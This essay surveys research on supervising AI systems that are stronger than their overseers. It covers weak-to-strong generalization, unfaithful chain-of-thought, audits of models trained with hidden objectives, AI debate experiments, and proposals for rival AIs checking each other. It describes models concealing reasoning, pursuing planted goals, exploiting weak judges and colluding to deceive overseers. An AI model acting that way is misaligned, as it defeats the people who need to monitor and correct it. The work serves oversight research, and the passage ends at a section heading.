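An overseer might not need to check every answer if a strong model could learn what its teacher meant and ignore the teacher's mistakes. In December 2023 Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They trained a large model on labels produced by a much smaller one, mistakes included. The larger model usually did better than its teacher.

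Burns and colleagues trained a larger model on a weaker teacher's labels and measured how much of the performance gap between them it closed. If the teacher scored 60%, and the larger model would have scored 90% after training on correct labels, a score of 80% would close two thirds of the gap. With a GPT-2-level teacher and a method that reinforced the larger model's own confident answers, GPT-4 performed close to GPT-3.5's level on a range of language tasks. It closed much less of the gap when predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, a task nearer to what supervisors do.

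A small model's mistakes may also differ from people's. A superhuman model would be trained on an enormous amount of human writing, so it might be very good at predicting human errors. It could then learn to give answers that the people training it would believe, rather than answers that were true.

In 2024 OpenAI dissolved the team that did this work, but others continued it. Hunter Lang, David Sontag and Aravindan Vijayaraghavan (2024) worked out conditions under which a student corrects its teacher. Roughly, the teacher's mistakes must be surrounded by similar cases that it gets right, so that the student doesn't learn the mistakes as a rule. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues removed the teacher and had a model choose labels consistent with each other. On questions about mathematics and common misconceptions, this worked about as well as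 training on correct answers. It failed when the goal was a preference that the model had no reason to guess, such as liking poems that mention the sun.

These experiments suggest that a capable model may already have a usable idea of what is true, and that weak supervision can sometimes bring it out. But in every case the researchers knew the correct answers, so they could measure whether training had worked. On questions no one can answer, they would see that the stronger model disagreed with its weaker supervisor but not which was right.

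### Reading the system itself

People can examine an AI system in ways that no patient can examine a surgeon. They can record every number in its network while it works, run it again from the same point, and change one part to see what happens. Many recent models also write out their reasoning before they answer. If an overseer could tell from these records whether a system's advice matched its internal conclusions, she might not need to judge the advice itself.

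A model's written reasoning is a useful but incomplete record of how it reached its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to test questions. When a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1's did 39% of the time. An overseer who read the reasoning would usually have missed the real cause of the answer.

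Findings from 2026 are more encouraging about deliberate concealment. In *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues told models to follow specific rules in their written reasoning. The models mostly failed, though they followed such rules much more often in their final answers. This suggests that current models can't easily control what their reasoning shows a reader, but they could get better at it. Training can also accidentally make the reasoning less reliable as evidence. Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that an error had exposed some models' reasoning to the training process that rewarded them, which may teach a model to write whatever reasoning earns a reward.

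Humans can examine a model's network directly rather than rely on what the model writes. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a concealed goal, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded, and the one that failed could only talk to the model. The successful teams could search the training data as well as examine the network, so the experiment doesn't show how much they could have learned from the network alone.

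A larger test, *AuditBench* (2026), had less encouraging results. Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models with planted behaviours that the models would not admit to, and had an AI investigator look for these behaviours with various tools. Tools for reading the network sometimes helped, but the investigator did best with tools that questioned the model in many different ways. Some tools that worked well on their own added little when the investigator had to interpret their output.

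In both experiments the researchers had planted the behaviour, so they could check the auditors' answers. They would have no known answer to check against for a goal that arose during ordinary training, and an audit that found nothing could mean that the model was honest or that the tools had missed something. A tool that detects false statements about arithmetic may also fail to detect a false statement about an economic plan, and testing it on such a statement would require someone who already knew the statement was false.

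## Does it help a human judge to hear two AI systems argue against each other?

A juror who has never studied accounting may not notice that a company's books are false, but she has a better chance if the opposing lawyer spends a month finding a forged invoice and shows it to her. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed supervising AI systems in a similar way.

In a debate, two AI systems, usually copies of one model, each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A judge, who may be much less capable than either system, decides which one gave more true and useful information. Only one can win, so each gains by exposing the other's errors. Irving and colleagues intended debate mainly for training. Developers would reward the winner so that models learned to give answers that hold up when challenged. A trained model could then answer questions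 without a debate.

Debate between two AI systems works only if lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues present this as a hypothesis to test by experiment, but they also explain how it could be true even when the judge could never answer the debated question herself.

### Narrowing a disagreement to one step

Suppose two human debaters, Alice and Bob, argue before a judge who wants to know how many prime numbers there are from 1 to 100 but has time to test only one number. The right answer is 25, and Alice says 26. Whenever Bob challenges one of her counts, Alice must divide that range in two and give a count for each part, and the judge checks that the two counts add up to the one Bob challenged. If that count is wrong, at least one of the two new counts must be wrong too, and Bob challenges a wrong one next.

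| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count |
|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 26 | 25 |
| 51–100 | 11 | 10 |
| 76–100 | 5 | 4 |
| 89–100 | 3 | 2 |
| 89–94 | 2 | 1 |
| 89–91 | 2 | 1 |
| 91 | 1 | 0 |

Alice ends up claiming that 91 is prime. The judge finds that 91 is 7 × 13, so Bob wins. The judge has checked six additions and one number. To check a count of the primes up to a billion, she would need only about 30 additions. If Alice had given the true count, Bob would have had nothing false to challenge.

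Ordinary questions can narrow in the same way. In an example from Irving and colleagues, Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that the express service takes only two weeks. The judge now has to decide whether the passport can arrive in time, and can ignore the weather, the beaches and the price of flights. If Alice then switches to Hawaii, she loses, because she has given up on Alaska.

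### What the theorem assumes

Irving and colleagues also proved how much a judge could learn from perfect debaters. Their judge is a procedure that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. With one adviser, the judge can settle NP questions, which are about whether there is a piece of evidence that the judge would accept. With an opponent as well, it can settle whether there is a piece of evidence that it would accept whatever the opponent replied. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "whatever" to the questions the judge can settle.

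If the number of turns can also grow polynomially, debate settles every problem in PSPACE. A single prover answering random questions can settle the same problems, but it has to turn them into algebra first, whereas debaters can argue about them directly.

The theorem assumes that both debaters play perfectly, which could take more computation than any real machine can do. It also assumes that the judge never misjudges the final step. A person might reject a true final step because it contradicts something she believes, or accept a false one because it contains words she doesn't know.

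Real debaters also need to be about equally capable. Irving and colleagues warn that if one is too strong, it may be able to tell lies the other can't refute. Using two copies of the same model makes their abilities equal, but doesn't guarantee that either copy can find the other's mistakes.

### Errors that neither debater can find

In 1876 the French mathematician Édouard Lucas proved that 2^67 − 1 was not prime, but his method didn't reveal the factors. Cole found them 27 years later, after working on the problem on Sundays for three years. Suppose that in 1890 Alice had claimed the number was prime because no whole number from 2 to about 12 billion (its square root) divides it. When Bob challenges her, she splits the range in two and says that neither half contains a divisor. Bob knows from Lucas's proof that one of these statements is false, but he can't tell which without doing the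 work Cole later did. If she kept halving the range, he would have to guess the correct half more than thirty times in a row to reach the divisor.

Bob could have won by presenting Lucas's proof instead, but there may be no such alternative when the false claim is about a drug or an economic policy. Researchers call this difficulty the obfuscated arguments problem. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano encountered it in 2020, when they had people debate counterintuitive physics questions.

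No simple rule for the judge solves the problem of long arguments whose errors are hard to locate. If a debater loses whenever it can't locate an error, long false arguments will win, but if it can win by saying that there must be an error somewhere, it can defeat long true arguments as well.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) addresses a closely related weakness of the 2018 scheme, in which an honest debater may need exponentially many steps of computation to win. The paper's new rules let the honest debater win with a polynomial number of steps, even against a liar who can use exponentially many. This helps if a manageable series of small human judgements could settle the question, because the debaters can then work through the whole argument, but not if the argument has more parts than either debater could examine.

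The new rules also cover systems that behave partly at random. Under the old rules, a dishonest debater could claim that a hundred coin tosses all came up heads and defend each toss separately as plausible.

In 2025 the same three researchers proposed prover-estimator debate, which deals with obfuscated arguments more directly. One system, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller ones. The other, the estimator, gives each one a probability, without having to say which is false. The prover can then argue that a probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that point.

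Suppose the prover's argument has 100 steps that must all be true, one step is false, and neither system knows which. The estimator gives each step a 99% chance of being true. That implies one error on average, so the judge has no reason to accept the conclusion. Disputing an estimate works roughly like a bet at the estimator's odds. If the prover picks a step and says that 99% is too low, it will gain a little 99 times in 100 and lose a lot once, so it can't expect to gain on average.

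With these rules, an honest debater needs only about as much computation as its opponent. The guarantee holds only for arguments whose conclusions don't change much when the probabilities given to their steps are slightly off. A correct argument with 100 essential steps may not qualify, because an estimator that gives each step a 99% probability makes the conclusion look doubtful even though it is certain. The honest prover would have to find an argument less sensitive to small errors, and some true claims may not have one.

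### Questioning two provers separately

Police often interview suspects in separate rooms so that they can't adjust their stories to match. In 1988 Michael Ben-Or, Shafi Goldwasser, Joe Kilian and Avi Wigderson applied this idea to proofs. In a multi-prover proof, a verifier questions two or more provers who can agree on a strategy beforehand but can't communicate once the questions begin.

Suppose two provers claim to have coloured a map with three colours so that neighbouring countries always differ. The verifier picks a border at random, then asks the first prover for the colours of both countries on it and the second prover for the colour of only one of them.

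The second prover doesn't know which border the verifier chose, so its answers amount to one fixed colouring of the map. If no proper colouring exists, at least one pair of neighbours must share a colour. When the verifier picks the border between them, the first prover has to change a colour to hide the clash, and then has at least an even chance of contradicting the second. On a map with 1,000 borders, each attempt has at least a 1 in 2,000 chance of catching the lie. After 20,000 attempts, the verifier will almost certainly have caught it.

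If the provers can talk to each other, the second repeats what the first said, and the verifier never catches them. The general theory has the same weakness. László Babai, Lance Fortnow and Carsten Lund proved in 1990 that provers who can't communicate can convince a verifier of any true answer in a class called NEXP, which includes questions whose solutions are too long for the verifier to read. Provers who communicate freely are in effect one prover, and can convince the verifier only of true answers in PSPACE, which most researchers believe is a smaller class.

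Debate requires each debater to try to defeat the other, but it doesn't require keeping them apart, since each hears everything the other says. If one debater agreed to raise only weak objections, the judge would in effect have a single adviser, and she might trust that adviser more because she thought an opponent had tested its claims.

Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters when both seemed honest, but decided that this could make the problem worse, because the debaters could collude on statements that were consistent but false. A contest with one winner removes the incentive to collude, if the systems care about winning. Engels and colleagues also assumed real opponents when they estimated a 51.7% success rate for debate, and they noted that advanced systems might work together to deceive the judge.

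### Early experiments

The first test of debate used images instead of language. Irving and colleagues had two programs argue about which digit appeared in a handwritten image by taking turns revealing one pixel at a time. The judge was a small image classifier that saw only six pixels. It identified 59.4% of digits correctly when the pixels were chosen at random. In the debates, the honest program won 88.9% of the time when its opponent had to name a false digit in advance, and 74.4% when the opponent could change its answer.

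Later researchers gave debaters an advantage by hiding a text from the judge. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Julian Michael and colleagues had people debate questions about short stories, and judges could read only the passages that the debaters quoted. The judges were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% with "consultancy", in which a single adviser argues for an answer that is wrong half the time.

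Akbir Khan and colleagues repeated this in 2024 with language models as debaters. Human judges answered 88% of questions correctly with the debates, compared with 60% without help. Weaker language models acting as judges improved from 48% to 76%. Debaters that were better at winning also made the judges more accurate.

Zachary Kenton and colleagues then tested weaker models as judges on a wider range of tasks, including mathematics and logic, where the debaters had no hidden text. Debate still beat consultancy, but it didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. The large gains therefore came from experiments in which the debaters had read something the judge hadn't. That is closer to helping a judge who lacks information than to helping a person supervise a system whose reasoning she can't follow.

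### Judges who already have an opinion

Consultancy is also easy to beat because its adviser is wrong half the time, which makes it much less reliable than most AI systems people would consult. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, set a harder test by telling people that the AI was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". Someone who always agreed with it would have been right on 75% of the questions.

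In their first study, 192 people answered questions on law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They could question a language model before giving a final answer, and half of them first read the model's arguments for both sides, a very short debate. This group scored 73% and the other group 69%, but the difference in how much the two groups improved was not significant. People who had read both sides did better on the questions that the model got wrong, which matter most for oversight. Recchia and colleagues had not planned this comparison, so it needs repeating.

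In their second study, 106 freelancers had about 20 minutes per question to check GPT-4's answer by researching online. Half also received the model's suggestions about what to look up. Those with the suggestions scored 73% and those without scored 74%. Neither group did better than someone who always agreed with the AI would have. Doing the research also made people more confident in the AI's answers, including the wrong ones.

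This study shows that time and access to sources may not be enough, but it included no debate, so it can't show whether an opponent would have helped. Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier, more hopeful experiment and found that people had probably done well partly because they had information the model lacked, an advantage that will shrink as models improve.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman and colleagues tested whether debate can correct mistaken beliefs about Covid-19. Debate improved people's judgments more than consultancy did, but it helped people who already held mainstream beliefs the most. With debate, human judges were right 70.1% of the time, while language models playing people with particular backgrounds and opinions were right 78.5% of the time.

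Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about who should judge. They recruited 507 people for five experiments on little-known scientific and technical topics. By design, about half the participants began with a false belief. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated in turns of up to 100 words. After debate, the judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, or roughly 15 more correct answers among about 90 people. With consultancy, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%.

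The comparison slightly favors debate, because its judges started about ten points lower than the consultancy judges and had more room to improve. The final score of 57.6% is also only slightly better than chance. Combining several judges' votes, weighted by their confidence, raised the score to 65.3%. Letting judges discuss the debate in a group did not improve it.

Results for AI judges varied widely. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while the much smaller Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. When Carro and colleagues instructed models to hold a false belief about the topic, debate reduced Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 13% to 8% but raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 4% to 20%. An AI judge would therefore need testing on the kind of question it would decide, because a good score on one set of claims would be weak evidence of its accuracy on another.

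### Does persuasive skill favour the truth?

Irving and colleagues admit that training AI systems to be as convincing as possible sounds like training them to deceive. They answer that an equally skilled opponent will expose the deception. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues tested this in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) with 369 people who read debates about detective stories. One AI system accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect, and both had access to the same facts.

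Liu and colleagues then rewrote one side's arguments to exploit a known bias, for example by adding jargon, logical fallacies or extra length. This moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side, whether that side was right or wrong. They had kept only rewrites that swayed at least one of six AI judges, so ordinary rhetoric might have less effect. The 30% of readers who correctly identified the manipulated side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other readers.

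The order of speaking seemed to matter even more. Judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But the experiment used only four stories, and the truthful side always spoke first in two and second in the other two. The difference might therefore come from the stories rather than the order.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, tested AI persuasion without an opponent. It compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations, most of them about British policy. AI moved people's opinions 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale than elite competitive debaters, including former world champions. In another experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a chat about something else, talking to AI raised the average gift by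 about 21 pence, and talking to a professional fundraiser by about 7 pence. Most of the effect on opinions faded within ten months.

AI's advantage seems to come from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and began almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Across the groups they compared, the number of factual claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. People could barely tell when they were hearing false claims, as the share of false claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with their sense that the persuader had made things up.

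These results are a serious warning about taking advice from a single AI system. They are weaker evidence against debate, because nobody in the conversations was assigned to point out false claims. But an opponent would struggle to answer the AI's claims, which averaged about 37 per conversation. Limiting the length of each turn, as Carro and colleagues did, makes answering them easier.

Irving and colleagues proposed a rule that lets a debater win by refuting any one of the opponent's arguments, so each extra false claim gives the opponent another way to win. They worry that judges may not follow the rule, and may still believe an emotionally convincing point after the opponent has shown that a lesser one was misleading.

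Persuasive skill did favour the truth in the experiments by Khan and colleagues. Their system marked quotations that really appeared in the story, so a skilled honest debater could find supporting passages that a liar could not fake. In the detective debates, the manipulation helped both sides and gave readers nothing more to check. Judges in those debates who said they had focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. They may have been better judges anyway, but the difference suggests that debate works best when the last disagreement is about something the judge can check.

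Training could make debaters better at persuading judges of the truth or better at misleading them. Carro and colleagues describe two 2026 experiments that trained models through debate. In one, training with a weaker AI judge improved accuracy in mathematical reasoning, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. In the other, debate training led to less of this exploitation than a standard method in which an AI system scores the answers.

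## How are rival AI systems supposed to restrain one another?

A debater can only talk, so if the judge believes the wrong side, the honest debater can't stop what happens next. Other proposals, most of which borrow from politics, would let rival AI systems block, expose or punish each other, in the hope of protecting people who can't follow the argument themselves.

### Madison's departments

In *The Federalist 51* (1788), an essay defending the proposed United States constitution, James Madison asked how to stop one branch of government from taking over the others. He thought written limits would not be enough. Each branch needed a will of its own, so its officials should have as little say as possible in choosing or paying the officials of another branch. Each branch's officials also needed legal powers to resist the other branches and a personal reason to use them. "Ambition must be made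 to counteract ambition," he wrote. A president who vetoes a bill that would weaken his office may care only about his own power, but he still protects the public from an overreaching legislature.

Madison knew that the branches of government could not all be equally strong. The legislature dominates in a republic, so he wanted to split it into two chambers, chosen in different ways and with as little connection to each other as possible.

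James Madison called rivalry among officials an "auxiliary" precaution because he saw a government's dependence on the people as the main control on it. Proposals for AI often reverse this order, making rivalry among AI systems the main control because people may no longer be able to judge or dismiss those systems.

Madison also considered how to protect a minority from a hostile majority. A power independent of both, such as a hereditary king, could protect the minority, but it might also side with the majority or turn on everyone. He preferred a society with so many competing interests that an unjust majority would rarely form. By the same reasoning, one powerful AI guardian would be a worse safeguard than many AI factions, provided the factions really had different interests.

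### Early versions for machines

A Foresight Institute blog post credits the roboticist Hans Moravec with the earliest influential version of this idea for machines, in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. Michael Anissimov, a writer on AI risk, objected that an AI system might not care about an invitation to join a society, because people's wish to belong evolved over millions of years of living in groups. The post replies that the system wouldn't need to feel grateful, because the advantages of belonging to a civilisation would leave it no other rational choice. That is plausible if the system gains more from trade and law than it could take by force, but much less plausible if it has no strong rivals.

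Eric Drexler's version is nearly as old, by his own account. In *MDL Intelligence Distillation* (2015), he recalls that around 1990 he told Marvin Minsky, who chaired his doctoral committee, about ways to manage untrustworthy AI systems. Minsky suggested that he write them up, but Drexler put it off. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, Drexler recalls that Minsky urged him to publish the idea that several untrustworthy systems could give trustworthy answers if they checked each other. *Life* quoted Minsky as warning that people might never get control back. If Drexler remembers correctly, Minsky also encouraged one of the main replies to that warning.

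### Brin's registered rivals

David Brin, a science fiction writer who trained as a physicist, wants AI systems to police each other. In *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else*, a 2023 essay for WIRED, he argues that only AI systems will soon be fast enough to catch other AI systems lying or cheating. People already set lawyers against lawyers and companies against companies, and he wants to do the same with machines, a method he calls reciprocal accountability. An older essay, *The Real Reason to Ensure AI Rights*, gives another reason for the method: no mind, however careful, can find all its own errors, so it needs critics.

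His scheme would work roughly like this:

1. Every AI system above a certain level of ability keeps a "Soul Kernel", a part of itself that stays in one known piece of hardware. The rest of the system can run anywhere.
2. Anyone who deals with the system can query that hardware to confirm its identity, much as a shop might check a driving licence.
3. People, companies and other AI systems refuse to do business with a system that fails the check. A weaker system needs a registered one to vouch for it.
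4. A system that exposes a rival's misconduct gets more memory, more processing power or access to physical resources.
5. A system can lose its kernel if a court rules against it or the owner of the hardware disowns it. It must then find another trusted host or offer a revised version of itself, or nobody respectable will deal with it.

Governments already pay people for similar help. In large cases, the US Securities and Exchange Commission gives whistle-blowers between 10% and 30% of the money it collects.

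Brin doubts that a central registry would be enough on its own, because institutions are slow and some countries and companies would profit from staying out. He thinks that refusing to do business with unregistered systems could spread faster than legislation. But a company could also profit by secretly hiring a cheap unregistered system, so his method doesn't remove the incentive to stay out.

He also worries that a system smarter than people could fake a purely digital identity, even one recorded on a blockchain (a shared ledger that is hard to alter). Tying the identity to hardware makes this harder but not impossible, since the customer still relies on a message that supposedly comes from the right machine.

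Brin declines to design the courts that would hear accusations. This is a serious gap, because rewarding AI systems for exposing misconduct also gives them a reason to invent it. In 1902 the French authorities in Hanoi paid residents for each rat's tail they handed in. Officials later saw live rats without tails, which people had apparently released to breed. An AI system rewarded for each fraud it uncovered might likewise provoke frauds or forge evidence of them, and someone would have to distinguish those cases from genuine discoveries.

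### Why identity comes first

In a blog post, *Can dumb apes plan for future AI demigods?* (2023), Brin puts separate identities first on his list of incentives, because rivalry isn't possible without them. He thinks most people imagine AI in one of three forms, and that none of them allows systems to hold each other accountable.

Brin compares three forms that AI could take to feudalism, chaos and despotism. In the first, a few companies or governments control all the powerful systems. A bank's AI system might expose a competitor's fraud, but the bank would tell it to keep quiet about the bank's own. In the second, AI systems copy themselves without limit and spread everywhere, so a court that shut down one guilty copy would leave thousands of others running. In the third, all AI systems merge into one, which has no rivals to report it.

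A lasting identity gives an AI system something to lose and lets people send rewards to the right system. If a system that sold fake insurance could drop its name after each fraud and return under a new one, neither a conviction nor a bad reputation would affect it.

But a separate name doesn't give a system what Madison called a will of its own. Ten registered systems could be copies of one model with the same goals. Brin sees part of this problem in *Contemplating Artificial Intelligence* (2026), where he expects that AI systems will easily divide themselves into units but may find it hard to keep the units separate enough to compete sincerely. He also accepts that competition soon collapses unless someone makes and enforces the rules, and he imagines a light-handed "overmind" that does only this. An overmind would again raise the problem of who restrains the most powerful system.

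Brin would let AI systems that grow and behave well reproduce by splitting into smaller ones, so that no single system becomes too strong. He admits that this "could be tricky" and that some would cheat. He also hopes that AI systems will choose competition once they notice how much more open societies have achieved than rigid hierarchies. He is guessing at what a machine would find persuasive, and a system that already dominated the others would have the least reason to agree. He told WIRED's readers that he didn't know whether his plan would work, but that nothing else could.

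### When collusion fails

Drexler starts from a different problem. Suppose that people ask several superintelligent systems for advice and use some of them to check the others. The check fails if the systems collude, meaning that they act together against the people who rely on it. He lists six conditions that make collusion easier and six that make it harder:

| Collusion is easier when | Collusion is harder when | Reason |
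|---|---|---|
| Only a few systems need to take part | Many systems need to take part | Each extra participant might refuse or make a mistake |
| It works even if some systems refuse | One refusal ruins it | A single honest critic can expose the others |
| The systems have similar histories and goals | Their histories and goals differ | Similar systems want similar things and can guess each other's choices |
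| Any two systems can communicate | Messages travel only through a few fixed channels | Systems that can't talk have trouble agreeing on a plan |
| They meet repeatedly and see each other's actions | Each acts once and mostly unseen | Nobody can reward loyalty or punish betrayal |
| They all know that these conditions hold | They lack shared knowledge of their situation | A system can't tell whether others will join in, or whether an invitation is a trap |

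An earlier version of the list had five pairs, and Drexler later added the one about communication.

The first three pairs affect each other. Suppose 20 AI systems review a plan, and each has a 90% chance of going along with a deception. If a majority vote decides, the deception will almost certainly pass. If a single objection can halt the plan, the deception passes only if all 20 go along, which has a 12% chance (0.9^20). But this calculation assumes that the systems decide independently. If they are copies that always make the same choice, the chance is 90%, however many there are.

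The stricter rule also halts more good plans. If each reviewer wrongly objects to 1% of good plans, 20 independent reviewers will halt about 18% of them. People would then have to investigate many false alarms, or they would start to ignore objections.

Business cartels show why it matters whether rivals can see each other's actions. In 1993 the Danish competition authority began publishing the prices that individual suppliers charged for ready-mixed concrete, hoping to increase competition. Within a year prices rose 15% to 20%, probably because each supplier could now see when another was undercutting it and respond.

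Drexler thinks engineers will create most of the obstacles to collusion through ordinary engineering. They get better answers by asking several different systems and having others check those answers for faults. They limit the connections between components so that a change in one doesn't disrupt the rest. They also get more consistent results from a fixed model that treats each problem as new, so the model has no past dealings with other systems to build on.

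Developers can meet Drexler's conditions, but some commercial incentives discourage it. Companies save money by running many copies of one model, and customers like assistants that remember earlier work and can message other assistants. A developer that meets the conditions may therefore have to give up some of these savings or features.

His 2015 report suggests how to create the last obstacle in the table, a lack of shared knowledge. Developers would have an AI system produce the smallest program that could still learn well. It would have no room for facts it didn't need and couldn't infer, such as the vocabulary of a particular language. Developers would then teach each copy one subject, so a system that designed aircraft might learn nothing about politics or the other systems. Today's language models are made in nearly the opposite way, since they learn from an enormous range of human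 writing before they specialise in anything. A developer who starts with one of them can limit what it is given about the current task, but can't easily limit what it has already learned about people, AI systems and deception.

Another objection is that dividing intelligence among specialised services will either make it too weak to be useful or leave one service dangerous by itself. Drexler replies that his argument about collusion relies on the systems' circumstances, which designers control, and doesn't assume any limit on their intelligence. Yudkowsky objects that very intelligent systems might cooperate with each other whatever circumstances people arranged for them.

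### Dividing the work

Drexler also divides large tasks so that no single system carries one out from start to finish. Suppose a town wants protection from floods.

1. Several AI systems propose plans, such as a higher river wall or a new reservoir, and criticise each other's proposals.
2. The town council chooses a plan. Other AI systems compete to point out problems and explain the options to the councillors.
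3. Specialised systems carry out the plan in small steps, such as ordering concrete or scheduling crews, and compete to deliver on time and within budget.
4. Separate systems monitor the spending, the deadlines and the safety rules, and report to the council, which can change the plan.

A system trying to put the reservoir in the wrong place would have to get its plan past the critics and the council, and the builders and monitors would then have to miss the problem. Drexler points out that organisations already work this way, and argues that neither the parts nor the whole would be "a superintelligent AI" with plans of its own.

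Brin wants rival AIs to be independent agents with reputations, property and something like citizenship, while Drexler wants them to be components with assigned jobs and preferably no lasting interests. Brin's proposal needs AIs to have long memories and stable identities, which make it possible to punish a cheat. Drexler thinks these traits also help systems collude, since systems that meet repeatedly can punish one that betrays the others. Developers could use the two proposals in different places, but they can't build one system that satisfies both.

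Leaving the choice to people helps only if the advice is honest. An adviser rewarded whenever a council's flood defences turn out well has a reason to exaggerate, because its plan can't succeed unless the council picks it. Drexler proposes rewarding the adviser for how well its plan would work if the council chose it. Winning the vote then doesn't increase its reward, so it has no reason to manipulate the councillors. But he accepts that companies competing for customers may still sell the most appealing advice instead of the best.

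Scott Alexander's *Book Review* (2019), about Drexler's work, reports a related worry that AI services may be much better at goals with a clear measure, such as maximising a company's profits, than at vague ones, such as making the company act responsibly. In the flood example, the monitors could easily check the budget but would find it harder to notice that the plan had moved the risk to a poorer town downstream.

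In later posts, Drexler calls this kind of arrangement an "open agency" and argues that language models suit it well because they can readily play many roles. A developer can therefore build one easily by using a single model as proposer, critic and monitor, but the three systems then share the same history, a condition that Drexler says makes collusion easier. Even without collusion, the critic may miss an error for the same reason that the proposer made it.

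### Good AI against bad AI

A simpler argument is that most AI systems will be on the right side. When OpenAI launched in December 2015, two of its founders, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, made this case to the journalist Steven Levy. Musk said that the best defence against misuse was to give AI to as many people as possible, so that no small group had overwhelming power. Altman compared AI to humanity, which he said can contain its occasional villains because most people are good. He thought a world with many AI systems was safer than one with a single system far stronger than everything else.

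In a 2019 online debate with Stuart Russell and others, Yann LeCun argued that a machine built only to neutralise a dangerous superintelligence would always beat it if the two had similar computing power, because specialised machines do better than general ones. The weak Go programs that beat KataGo give his argument some support, but "always" is too strong, since general language models have overtaken specialised programs at many language tasks.

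Scott Alexander replied to OpenAI's founders within a week, in his essay *Should AI Be Open?*. He granted that sharing AI would prevent a monopoly if machines improved slowly and were easy to control. If they improved very quickly, the first group to run a new design might become unbeatable before anyone else had finished testing it. If they were hard to control, publishing each advance would let the most careless group get ahead by skipping the safety work that slowed the others.

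In January 2016, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever discussed the essay with Musk in emails that the company published in 2024. Sutskever accepted that openness could help someone unscrupulous build an unsafe system, and wrote that it would make sense to become less open as AI advanced. Musk agreed.

Alexander argues mainly against publishing designs, so his argument doesn't rule out several careful companies building rival systems in secret. But it also challenges an assumption in Altman's comparison, because good people's AI systems are a defence only if they do what those people want. If nobody can reliably control such systems, giving them to a billion well-meaning people adds a billion systems that may act against their owners' wishes. Brin and Drexler at least try to address this problem with schemes that should work even when individual systems are untrustworthy.

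### Counting who could have prevented the harm

*Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (Mohsen and Naumov, 2026) gives a mathematical version of mutual restraint. It calls an agent responsible for a harmful outcome if, at some point on the way to it, the agent could have guaranteed that no harm would happen, whatever the others did. A group has "k-oversight" if at least k agents are responsible for every harmful outcome. With two-oversight, whenever harm occurs, at least two agents could each have prevented it alone.

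Their small example has three factories and three lakes. Factory 1 must dump its waste in lake A or B, factory 2 in B or C, and factory 3 in C or A. They act in that order, and each can see what the earlier ones did. If two factories use the same lake, its fish die.

Suppose factory 1 chooses A and factory 2 chooses B. Factory 3 can save all the fish by choosing C, so if it chooses A instead, it is responsible. Now suppose factory 1 chooses A and factory 2 chooses C. Factory 3 will kill fish whatever it does. If factory 2 had chosen B, factory 3 might then have chosen A, so factory 2 couldn't have guaranteed a good result either, and nobody is responsible. The same is true of four of the six ways the fish can die.

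If one company controls factories 2 and 3, the gap disappears. The company can answer A with B and C, or B with C and A, and the fish survive either way, so the group now has one-oversight. No division of the three factories achieves two-oversight.

In a larger example, three more factories open, with the same choices of lake as the first three. Stricter standards mean it now takes four loads of waste to kill a lake's fish. One AI agent decides for factories 1 to 3 and another for factories 4 to 6.

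- The first agent can put one load in each lake. Only two of the later factories can reach any given lake, so no lake ends up with more than three loads.
- The second agent can also put one load in each lake. Only two of the earlier factories can reach any given lake, so again no lake gets more than three.

Either agent can therefore protect the fish even if the other tries to kill them. If the company instead used three agents, each controlling one early factory and one late one, it would still have only two-oversight.

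Mohsen and Naumov prove that whenever people can achieve k-oversight by redistributing decisions among agents, they can do so with only k agents. They also give an efficient procedure that finds such an arrangement or shows that none exists. Adding more AI systems therefore increases this kind of protection only if the decisions themselves allow it.

Two-oversight protects people against one rogue agent, and three-oversight against two that collude. Both guarantee that another agent could prevent the harm, but not that it would. If each of two agents carelessly failed to protect the fish 10% of the time, and their failures were independent, the fish would die at most 1% of the time. If the agents were copies that failed on the same days, the fish could die 10% of the time. The method also requires a complete map of the possible decisions and a list of the harmful outcomes. People can draw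 these up for six factories, but not for a superintelligence acting in the wider world.

### What the proposals take for granted

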